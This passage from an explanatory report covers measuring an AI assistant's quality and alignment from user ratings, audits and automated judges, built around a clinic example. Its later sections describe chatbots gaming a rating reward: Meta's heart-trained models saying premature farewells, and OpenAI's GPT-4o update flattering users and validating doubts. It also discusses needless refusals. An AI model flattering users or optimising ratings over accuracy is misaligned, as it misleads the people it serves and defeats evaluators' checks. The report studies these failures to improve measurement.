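error = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *σ*

Here *N* is the population size, *n* the number of responses, *σ* the standard deviation of answers across the population, and *ρ* the correlation between a person's answer and whether they responded. In the clinic's example *ρ* is only 0.03, but with 180 ratings from 10,000 patients that is enough to produce the nine-point error. A random sample of about 20 patients would be about as accurate. For the Facebook survey in April 2021, the equivalent random sample was smaller than 10.

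The trend in a clinic's ratings can be right even if the level is wrong, but only while the same kinds of people keep responding. *Who's in Charge?* treats the trend in users' thumbs ratings of Claude as meaningful, and warns against comparing the absolute rates with general traffic. The Facebook survey's error grew from a few points in January 2021 to 17 in May, so the survey exaggerated the change as well as the level. The clinic's satisfaction rate could also fall suddenly if it moved the thumbs-down button to a more visible place.

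### When weighting the ratings works

Survey statisticians use weights to correct for unequal response. A person's weight is one divided by their probability of being in the sample, so it is the number of people that person represents (Dagdoug and Haziza, 2026, *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*). For nonresponse, statisticians estimate this probability.

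Suppose 6,000 of the clinic's patients ask about paperwork and 4,000 ask about medicines. Of the paperwork patients, 90% are satisfied and 3% leave a rating, which gives 162 thumbs up and 18 down. Of the medicine patients, 65% are satisfied and 1% leave a rating, which gives 26 up and 14 down. Overall, 85% of the ratings are positive, but only 80% of the patients are satisfied. Weighting each rating by the number of patients it represents, about 33 for paperwork and 100 for medicines, corrects the score to (162 × 33.3 + 26 × 100) / 10,000, or 80%.

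The correction works here because satisfied and dissatisfied patients with the same kind of question are equally likely to rate. It fails when satisfaction affects who responds. The log then shows 160 thumbs up and 20 down, which fits 80% satisfaction if 2% of satisfied patients and 1% of dissatisfied patients respond, but fits 50% satisfaction equally well if those rates are 3.2% and 0.4%.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) used a simulation to measure this bias. It took about 10,000 chatbot answers, of which GPT-4 had graded 62% as good, and simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to leave a rating on a bad answer as on a good one. The raw share of thumbs up was 26%, and weighting by topic raised it only to 38%. When the chance of a rating depended on the topic alone, the weighted estimate was off by 0.2 percentage points.

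Their own method reached 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%, by assuming in advance that dissatisfied users respond about two and a half times as readily as satisfied ones. An operator can't read that ratio from a dashboard, although Morandi and Viswanathan think so, because a dashboard shows only how many thumbs of each kind arrived. Turning those counts into response rates requires knowing how many users were satisfied. The assumption could also be backwards, with satisfied users responding more readily. In Hong and Potteiger's customer-service data, the customers who left ratings seemed happier than the rest, so this correction would have raised an already inflated figure.

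A more elaborate correction has the same limit. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) combines weights with a language model's prediction of each person's answer. In its simulations, the estimate had little bias if either the model of who responds or the model of the answers was right. When people's answers affected whether they responded, the estimate was off by about 23 percentage points, and the 95% intervals almost never contained the true value. The method also needs a list of everyone invited, which a clinic won't have if it logs only the ratings it receives.

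Weighting the ratings cannot represent people who had no chance to respond, such as patients whose drafts a reviewer stopped. The clinic can phone a random sample of the 9,820 patients who received a reply but gave no rating. If it reaches 100 of them and 80 are satisfied, it can estimate the group's satisfaction at 80%, with a margin of about eight percentage points. Patients who don't answer the phone can still bias the estimate, though on a smaller scale, so calling them again a few times is more useful than adding more patients to the list.

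### Correcting an automated judge with an audit sample

An automated judge can grade every draft, which removes nonresponse, but its grades contain errors. Suppose the judge passes 92% of the 10,000 drafts. The clinic draws 200 at random and has pharmacists and clinicians grade them against the same written standard. A draft fails if it is wrong, incomplete or unclear, so the failure rate can be far higher than 2%. The judge passes 91% of the 200 and the experts pass 84%.

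The judge is therefore about seven points too generous, and the clinic can subtract this from the judge's result for all drafts:

0.92 − (0.91 − 0.84) = 0.85

This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. They point out that survey statisticians already used the version for averages under the name "difference estimator". The 95% interval is

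estimate ± 1.96 × √(*s*²/*n* + *s*ⱼ²/*N*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences between judge and experts on the *n* audited drafts, and *s*ⱼ is that of the judge's grades on all *N*. If *s* is 0.35, the interval runs from about 80% to 90%.

The method makes no assumption about how good the judge is, but it requires a random audit sample and a judge that the clinic has not tuned on the same 200 drafts. If staff rewrite the judge's instructions until it agrees with the experts on those drafts, the difference shrinks for those drafts but not necessarily for others.

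A standard deviation of 0.35 fits the following results:

| | Experts pass | Experts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 162 | 20 |
| Judge fails | 6 | 12 |

The judge is a poor detector of bad answers, since it passes 20 of the 32 drafts that the experts fail. It also adds very little precision. The experts' grades alone would give 84% with a margin of 5.1 points, and the corrected estimate has a margin of 4.9. PPI++, a refinement, multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor that the clinic chooses to minimise the variance. A factor of about 0.55 reduces the margin here to 4.6 points, which the experts' grades alone would match only with 245 graded drafts instead of 200.

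Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, using real LLM judges and a different kind of correction. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. For every judge, the human labels alone would have given a more precise result. On an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to improve precision.

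Their correction uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of good answers it passes) and its specificity (the share of bad answers it fails). In the table these are 162/168, or 96%, and 12/32, or 37.5%. The formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from medical testing:

(judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This has the same structure and weakness as the formula for working backwards from reviewers' rejections. The denominator, called Youden's J, is only 0.34 for this judge. The clinic's estimate would be 87%, with a margin of error of about ten points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples.

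Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it can still give the correct rate when the quality of the answers changes after the audit. Suppose a new version of the assistant meets the standard only 70% of the time, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge will pass about 86% of its drafts. A clinic that subtracts last month's seven points will report 79%, while one that uses Rogan–Gladen will report the correct 70%.

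That advantage disappears if the judge is worse at spotting one version's errors than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models' answers to biology questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's, barely better than guessing. Correcting both models' scores with one model's audit could give a confident but wrong result about which model was better. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with its uncertainty, before anyone relies on a corrected comparison. The clinic should therefore audit a new random sample for every new version, so that it can use prediction-powered inference and notice if the judge has become less reliable.

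The clinic can also audit more of the drafts that look risky if it sets each draft's chance of selection in advance and weights the audited drafts accordingly. It knows these chances exactly, unlike patients' chances of responding. Letting an auditor pick suspicious drafts as the month goes on is riskier, because most of these methods assume that earlier results don't influence which cases people label. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes newer versions that allow earlier results to guide the selection.

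The clinic should keep patients' complaints as a separate input even if its judge is well corrected, because the judges that Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested often missed genuine fixes.

### How an average can pick the worse version

Suppose the clinic has corrected its figures and must choose between two versions of the assistant. Version A has a satisfaction rate of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.90, and version B has 0.92 and 0.80. With equal weights, A scores 0.85 and B scores 0.86, so the clinic would choose B even though it makes twice as many errors as A.

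Giving accuracy more weight helps here, since A wins once that weight is above about 55%. But *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that under any weighted average, one system can score higher than another and still be worse on the measure that matters most. In the proof, one system scores zero on that measure and perfectly on all the others, while the other system gets the same low score on every measure. People are also tempted to choose the weights after seeing which version wins. The next section discusses one such combination, for which Meta has published the weights it used.

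Other ways of combining the two numbers don't settle the matter either:

| Rule | Version A | Version B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.850 | 0.860 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0.849 | 0.858 | B |
| Lower of the two | 0.80 | 0.80 | Tie |
| Accuracy of at least 0.85, then satisfaction | Passes | Fails | A |

A very low value pulls down the geometric mean, here the square root of the product, much more than it pulls down an average. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the geometric mean for this reason, and avoids taking the lowest value because one badly measured component could then determine the whole score. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) compared five rules for grading audits of AI agents. Averages often overstated how much assurance an audit gave, while the minimum and the product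 rarely did. But the minimum, the mean and the product were about equally good at ranking audits by their worst case. Neither the minimum nor the product helps the clinic, because both still treat a point of satisfaction as comparable to a point of accuracy.

A minimum threshold avoids that comparison. A version has to reach the required accuracy before the clinic looks at its ratings, so high ratings can't make up for low accuracy. The clinic should apply the threshold to the lower end of the confidence interval. If the estimate is 85% and the interval runs from 80% to 90%, the true accuracy could still be below a threshold of 85%.

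If the clinic can estimate the consequences in money, it can use those amounts instead of arbitrary weights. Suppose one more satisfied patient is worth 5 euros. Version B's 12-percentage-point gain in satisfaction is then worth 0.60 euros per reply. Its 10-point increase in errors outweighs that gain if an average error costs more than 6 euros. B might therefore be acceptable for questions about opening hours but never for questions about doses.

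The clinic therefore also needs separate results by stakes. Suppose 9,000 of its drafts are low-stakes and 99% of them are right, while 1,000 are high-stakes and 70% are right. Overall accuracy is 96.1%. If an update raises low-stakes accuracy to 99.9% and lowers high-stakes accuracy to 65%, overall accuracy rises to 96.4%, even though high-stakes errors rise from 300 to 350. A correction that works overall can also increase bias within a subgroup. Tigre and Souto cite a study of simulated survey answers in which a correction for the whole population made the bias for women 58.5% larger. The clinic should audit each stakes group separately and correct the judge within it.

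A higher number can also mean better behaviour on one measure and worse behaviour on another. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examines a combination of three benchmarks, two that reward a model for refusing harmful requests and a third about refusing harmless requests. The scores partly cancelled each other out when they were averaged without adjustment. Reversing the third benchmark's scores improved the combined score more than a better method of choosing test questions did. A clinic can catch this mistake by checking that a higher number means better behaviour on every component.

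### A limit on severe failures

Severe failures, such as a double dose of a dangerous medicine, are too rare to change an average score much. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) criticises average-case scores in medicine and other fields for this reason. The clinic can set a limit on severe failures, so that good results elsewhere cannot make up for exceeding it.

Checking such a limit takes a lot of data. If experts find no severe failures in 200 randomly chosen drafts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 150 a month. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, they would have to grade about 3,000 drafts and find no severe failures. The clinic could pool several months of audits as long as the assistant doesn't change. It could also run the assistant on thousands of invented messages about dangerous situations, which would reveal faults but not how often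 they occur with real patients.

A limit of zero on the rate of severe errors is impractical. With 10,000 drafts a month, even a very good assistant will eventually produce one, and staff who know that any report means failure may stop reporting. A better rule requires the estimated rate to stay below the limit and the clinic to investigate every known case, whether from the audit, a reviewer's rejection or a patient's complaint, before it lets the assistant handle more questions of that kind.

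### Scoring the draft and the reply

The clinic has to score drafts before human review to learn how well the assistant performs, and score the replies that pass review to learn how good the replies patients receive are. Suppose reviewers stop 12 of the 32 audited drafts that the experts failed, and 5 of the 168 that the experts passed. Patients then receive 183 replies, of which 163 (89%) meet the standard.

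| | Drafts that pass | Bad drafts stopped | Good drafts stopped | Replies that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This month | 168 of 200 (84%) | 12 of 32 | 5 of 168 | 163 of 183 (89%) |
| Next month | 160 of 200 (80%) | 24 of 40 | 5 of 160 | 155 of 171 (91%) |

In the second month, the assistant has got worse and the reviewers have got better. A clinic that scored only the replies might decide it could manage with fewer reviewers.

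The clinic can also calculate its catch rate by grading the same drafts at both points. Here it is 12 out of 32, or 38%, with a 95% interval from about 23% to 55%. The estimate is rough but based on the assistant's real errors, whereas planted errors may be easier or harder to spot. The experts should grade both versions of any edited draft to see whether the fault is gone.

If an expert auditing the replies finds a double dose in a draft that a reviewer has just approved, the clinic must correct it before sending it. To keep the statistics clean, the clinic can record the reviewer's decision first and hold the reply until the expert has graded the draft. For urgent messages, this requires having an expert on duty.

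### When caution is the right answer

A score can also penalise the assistant for behaving well. If a patient doesn't say which heart tablet she takes, the best draft may be a question or a referral to the pharmacist. A judge that checks for a complete answer will fail that draft. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* notes that evaluations of single replies can penalise such behaviour as evasive even when it is right.

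Counting all caution as success would reward needless refusals, so the experts have to decide in each case whether the patient's message and record contained enough for a safe, direct answer. Suppose 20 of the 200 audited drafts ask a question or refer the patient, and the experts find 15 of these appropriate and 5 needless. All 20 can pass on correctness, since none contains a wrong statement, and the 5 needless ones are counted in a separate measure with its own limit. Treating all 20 as failures would lower the pass rate from 84% to 74% and encourage developers to make the assistant guess.

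When a reviewer asked to confirm an answer clicks "cannot judge", the clinic should not count that as a rejection or as an error by the assistant.

### The algorithm

1. Before the month begins, write down what counts as a pass, a severe failure and needless caution. Define the stakes groups, set a threshold for each measure, and don't change any of this after seeing results.
2. Log every draft, including those the trigger let through, with the reviewer's action and each invitation to rate.
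3. Draw a random audit sample of drafts before review, separately in each stakes group. Take a larger share of the high-stakes drafts and record each draft's chance of selection.
4. Have experts grade the sample without seeing the judge's grade or the reviewer's decision.
5. Run the automated judge on all drafts. In each stakes group, subtract the judge's average error on the audited drafts from its overall result, and calculate the interval. For an overall figure, weight the groups by their share of all drafts.
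6. Have the experts grade what reviewers did with the audited drafts. Calculate the catch rate, the false-rejection rate and the share of delivered replies that pass.
7. Weight patients' ratings by type of question, phone a random sample of those who gave none, and estimate satisfaction from both. Send every complaint about facts to a pharmacist.
8. Compare severe failures from all sources with their limit. If the assistant exceeds it, stop here and don't release the version, whatever its other results.
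9. Compare the less favourable end of each interval with its threshold. A version that misses one fails, and one with too little data needs a larger audit.
10. If several versions pass, rank them by the expected value of their replies, using the losses and benefits from the decision rule. Use satisfaction to choose between versions that are otherwise about equal.

The clinic uses approvals only in step 6, where it checks how reliable they are against the experts' grades, and doesn't include them as a component of the score. If it has no experts available for steps 4 and 6, it can still publish its raw figures under their own names, such as "share of drafts approved", but it has no basis for calling them an alignment score. Even if it completes all ten steps, the clinic has to test whether the results predict anything beyond its own audit.

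### Publishing a profile

The best argument for a single number is that somebody has to make a yes-or-no decision. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, gives each system one top-level grade so that people without technical training can decide whether to buy or release it. It also publishes a grade for each type of hazard. The clinic can likewise put "approved for paperwork, not for medicines" at the top of its report, with a profile below it. This one adds an audit of 100 high-stakes drafts, of which 80 passed:

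| Measure | Result | 95% range | Clinic's threshold | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drafts that pass | 85% | 80–90% | At least 75% | Yes |
| High-stakes drafts that pass | 80% | 72–88% | At least 85% | No |
| Delivered replies that pass | 89% | 85–94% | At least 80% | Yes |
| Severe failures in high-stakes drafts | 0 of 100 | Up to about 3% | Below 0.1% | Not shown |
| Errors caught by reviewers | 38% | 23–55% | At least 20% | Yes |
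| Needless caution | 2.5% | 1–6% | At most 10% | Yes |
| Satisfied patients | 80% | 72–88% | None | – |

An average of these results would look respectable, and nobody could tell from it that the assistant isn't ready to answer questions about medicines. The clinic can also see from the profile that it should next improve the high-stakes drafts and audit more of them. Readers who disagree with a threshold can apply their own, which they couldn't do with only a published average. A parent may want a much higher threshold for children's doses, and a manager who cares mainly about waiting times may accept more or less needless caution.

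## What happened when ratings were used to train and release chatbots

In the clinic's procedure, patients' ratings only help to choose between versions that have already met every other threshold. Meta and OpenAI gave ratings a larger role by training chatbots to get high ratings, and both companies later published accounts of what went wrong.

### Meta's heart reactions

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can press and hold a message to leave a heart, and about 0.1% of messages get one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its Llama models to earn more hearts. Recommendation systems have long learned from clicks and likes, and two earlier chatbot projects, JUICER (2022) and BlenderBot 3x (2023), had used people's feedback to correct poor replies and retrain the model. To train Llama, Meta instead used hearts from everyday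 use directly as a reward.

The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave them tended to come back. New users who marked ten percentage points more of their first-day messages with a heart had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs up, the odds were 5% higher. People may return because a chatbot is useful or because it is pleasant, so this does not show that the answers with hearts were good.

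First, a small model learned from a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. On later conversations, it scored a reply that got a heart above one that didn't about 85% of the time. Then a larger model, Llama 3 70B, wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for changing too much from its original version.

Two other models scored helpfulness and safety, based on the judgements of expert annotators. Their weights were always 0.7 and 0.3. The researchers gave the heart predictor a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and tried the three resulting versions on live users, with at least a million prompts each:

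| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, a 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The 95% interval runs from about 19% to 37% for the larger increase and from about 1% to 19% for the smaller one. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may have sent many.

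Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and then 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. The scoring model learned from pairs of answers, so a difference in scores corresponds to a probability that annotators prefer one answer to the other. If Meta reported the scores on their original scale, annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the most heart-driven version's about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable loss, and to the middle version's about 52% of the time, which is a small one.

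Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together, and they suggest that helpfulness fell because training harder for hearts left less room to improve anything else. Safety did conflict with hearts. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the predictor gave low scores even to refusals that were right. Filtering such cases out of its training data barely helped. The researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate, but it did so only partly, and safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both versions.

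The trained models began to say goodbye when users weren't leaving. This happened because users often leave a heart on the last message of a pleasant chat, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. Han and colleagues give "Bye! Sending Love!" as a typical closing. The models also asked about half as many follow-up questions. One replied to a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you," and the version with the highest weight sometimes repeated its farewell turn after turn when the user typed gibberish.

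This is over-optimisation, in which training raises a measure so far that it no longer reflects what it was meant to track. A heart on a farewell had been a sign that the conversation went well, but ending a conversation early does not make it go well. At our clinic, an assistant with the same habit might say goodbye to the patient instead of asking which heart tablet she takes.

### What a correlation of 0.95 shows

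Before training on hearts, the researchers checked whether the predictor could forecast how users would react to a new model. They took ten versions of the chatbot, none trained directly to earn hearts, and averaged each version's predicted scores on the same 10,000 prompts. They compared these averages with the change in hearts when real users tried each version. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation.

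The result shows that Meta can predict hearts, but the comparison did not include the quality of the answers. Suppose our clinic has two equally friendly versions of its assistant, and one gets twice as many doses wrong. If patients can't tell, both versions will get the same predicted and actual ratings, so even a perfect forecast would not warn the clinic about the doses.

Han and colleagues found that their predictor seemed poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and concluded that it would probably be useful only for tone and style. The live results fit that conclusion, since hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, and the most visible change in the replies was a more cheerful tone.

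The correlation held up fairly well once training began, though it could have broken down because it came from models that nobody had trained to earn hearts. The average predicted score rose by about 18% at the lower weight and 33% at the higher one, both within the intervals for the live increases. So the score still roughly predicted what users would like, even as the model became less helpful.

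The researchers list stronger predictors among their next steps. These would help where the predictor misjudges users' reactions, but even a perfect predictor would have rewarded farewells if users kept giving them hearts.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for *The New York Times* by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that when a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

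OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release in detail. Tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good. In a small user trial, the company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers who talked to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's published rules for the model discourage sycophancy, but its release process had no test for it. The company released the update because of the good results with users, and later called this the wrong decision.

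Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful. The version that won the trial, known internally as HH, was the one users preferred and the one that made them most likely to return each day. Members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and to keep them talking. They had opened an internal discussion channel about sycophancy before the release.

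OpenAI's explanation of why the model changed is less certain than its account of what it did and saw. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believed that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift.

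OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but its account includes no comparison with a version that lacked only the thumbs reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, and write that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, similarly attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback.

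The late March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". If OpenAI added the extra thumbs reward only in April, it can't explain the March version's behavior. OpenAI may have used thumbs data in other ways before then, since it named them in its first statement as one of the signals it uses to teach its models. The thumbs reward therefore seems likely to have contributed to the April problem, but it was probably not the only cause of ChatGPT's sycophancy that spring.

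The user trial was a poor check on this error because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If users give a thumbs up to flattery, a model trained on those ratings will flatter them, and a trial that counts thumbs-up ratings will favour it. How often users came back was not an independent check either, since HH also did better on that measure.

It is less clear why so many users complained once everyone had the update. The people who complained publicly may differ from those who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or flattery may be pleasant at first and tiresome after a few days. OpenAI's first statement supports the second explanation, since the company says it did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

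OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process and improve its other tests and trials.
- It would give more weight to the testers' hands-on impressions.
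- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The company's first statement said that it was revising how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction would carry heavy weight, but the company did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Whether the revision helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction, since counting how many users came back would have favoured HH.

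### Why training magnifies the errors of a rating

Both companies used a measure that was right much of the time. Such a measure can still do harm, because training searches for the answers that score highest, and these include the ones the measure overrates most.

Suppose a patient hopes to hear that she can take two tablets. The assistant writes several drafts, and a model that predicts patients' ratings picks one to send. In one draft in ten, the assistant wrongly tells her she can. The predictor gives every correct draft 0.6 and most wrong drafts 0.4. But one wrong draft in ten is so warm and reassuring that it scores 0.9. Wrong drafts score 0.45 on average, so the predictor seems to favour correct drafts.

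| Drafts to choose from | Chance that the chosen draft is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 100 | 63% |

With four drafts, the predictor makes the assistant safer because it rejects unconvincing wrong answers. With 100 drafts, at least one is usually warm but wrong, and the predictor picks it. A clinic that tested the predictor only with four drafts would have good evidence that it worked, but would be badly misled about how well it works with 100.

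Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. In an idealised form of training, the probability of each answer *y* becomes proportional to

(original probability of *y*) × *e*^(*βr*)

where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is how hard the training pushes. Sycophancy on a question increases exactly when the average of *e*^(*βr*) is higher among the agreeing answers than among the correcting ones. When *β* is small, this amounts to comparing average rewards. When it is large, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh all the others, as in the table.

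The shift also depends on *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is now the chance that the model agreed with the user's false belief before this training. If the model never agreed, this kind of training has no agreement to amplify. Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that rewards often favoured agreement and that this changed behaviour in every setup they considered. They propose reducing the reward for agreement by just enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level.

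The bias in the reward can come from the raters. Experiments have found that users prefer answers that agree with them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of Anthropic's training data, which found that matching a user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

But ratings are not the only cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training, using three tests. Most of it was there before the models were trained on preferences. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and in some cases lowered it. One model abandoned correct answers under pressure from the user 53.4% of the time before this stage and 48.0% afterwards.

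This fits the theory better than it first appears, because in the theory training amplifies a tendency the model already has, and the rate can fall when the reward favours correction. The study is weak evidence about how thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings affected GPT-4o, because its models are small (3 to 8 billion parameters) and learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, not from live users' reactions. It is better evidence that dropping ratings from training will not get rid of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues point to the example conversations used in an earlier stage of training, which developers choose and are responsible for, not users.

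### How laboratories have used ratings since

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes how the company scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and made lower scores part of the reward in training GPT-5. On a fixed set of test conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. In early trials with real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

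The trials with real traffic are stronger evidence, because a model can learn to score well with a grader on the kinds of conversation it was trained on. But if the same grader produced both the training reward and the trial results, part of the improvement could still come from grader errors that training magnified. OpenAI also kept using people's preferences to train the router, which selects the model that answers.

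Users' approval still mattered commercially. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 cold, and that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

Anthropic has described a different use of thumbs ratings. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a classifier to check for sycophancy in about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. The classifier found it in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude and 9% when they didn't.

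To reduce this, Anthropic wrote artificial conversations with similar pushback and had another copy of Claude grade the answers against the company's published constitution. It then tested the new models on real conversations in which an older model had been sycophantic. Users had shared these conversations by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The clicks supplied difficult test cases but were not used to judge whether an answer was sycophantic.

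In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Many other things changed between the models, so Anthropic does not attribute the drop to the new training data alone. It also acknowledges that its automated graders can misclassify conversations. The graders were Claude models too, so they may share some of the faults they were used to detect.

Reducing sycophancy can also make a chatbot too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. In its June 2026 results for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more of these "wet blanket" replies. A model that contradicted every user would get a perfect score for avoiding sycophancy, so a developer has to measure both faults. In our clinic, an example of the second fault would be an assistant that lectures a patient about forgetting her tablet.

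OpenAI now also requires a model to pass alignment tests before its own staff may use it, according to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra. The results highlighted there are about behaviour such as staying within authorised limits, so they provide little evidence about flattery.

### The case for keeping ratings

Developers who ignored ratings would lose information that is hard to get in any other way, because they can only test for failures they have thought of. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy for some time without adding a test for it, and noticed the problem within days of the release by monitoring how people used the model and what they said about it. The company also argues that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

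Han and colleagues argue instead that expert annotators may not want what ordinary users want. Annotators follow researchers' guidelines and may, for example, overvalue thoroughness when a user wants a short, friendly answer. Users are the better judges of matters of taste. Meta's version with the lower weight shows that a company can gain some approval while losing little helpfulness, although that version also had more safety violations.

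Even so, Han and colleagues recommend using their predictor in release decisions only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety, because on its own it would mainly reward a positive tone. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer is already helpful enough. This would work like the clinic's thresholds, so a cheerful farewell couldn't make up for a poor answer.

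### Monitoring, releasing and training

The more decisions people or software base on a rating, the more harm its errors can do. If our clinic only monitors its ratings, patients' fondness for reassurance will inflate the average without making the assistant more reassuring. But if staff keep rewording the assistant's instructions until the average goes up, the assistant can become more reassuring, because staff are then training it by hand. The clinic can avoid this by using low ratings to decide which replies to read, and fixing only the faults it finds in them.

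A company that releases the best-rated of five candidates will tend to pick one whose ratings overstate its quality. The effect is small with only five candidates, but it could accumulate, because the clinic may make such a choice every few months and each new version may build on the last winner. The thresholds in the clinic's procedure limit this effect.

Training applies far more pressure. Meta's runs took about 10,000 steps of 128 examples each, or roughly a million choices if each example was a choice among four answers. At that scale, even a mild preference for farewells changed how the model talked. A clinic might reasonably train its assistant on ratings of tone, with a low weight and frequent checks, but not on patients' ratings of dosing advice.

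Once a developer trains on a rating, that rating becomes much less useful for deciding whether to release the resulting chatbot. Meta's 28% increase in hearts shows that the training increased what it was meant to increase, and OpenAI's user trial probably tested partly the same thing. If the clinic trains on stars, it has to base the release decision on something else, such as the pharmacists' grades, and keep those grades out of the training data.

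## Testing whether the score measures alignment

Suppose our clinic keeps its pharmacists' grades out of the training data and wants to publish the corrected share of drafts that pass, 85%, as its alignment score. Even if the clinic has calculated that share correctly, it may not measure alignment. Psychologists have worked on this problem since the 1950s, because anxiety and intelligence, like alignment, can't be observed directly.

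### What construct validity requires

The simplest way to validate a test is to compare it with a measure people already trust. A multiple-choice spelling test, for example, should rank pupils much as a dictation does. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) covers the harder case where no such measure is fully adequate. In its invented example, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. That is enough to predict sweating, but not to claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because ambitious students might sweat too. If scores also correlate at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career goals, ambition becomes an unlikely explanation.

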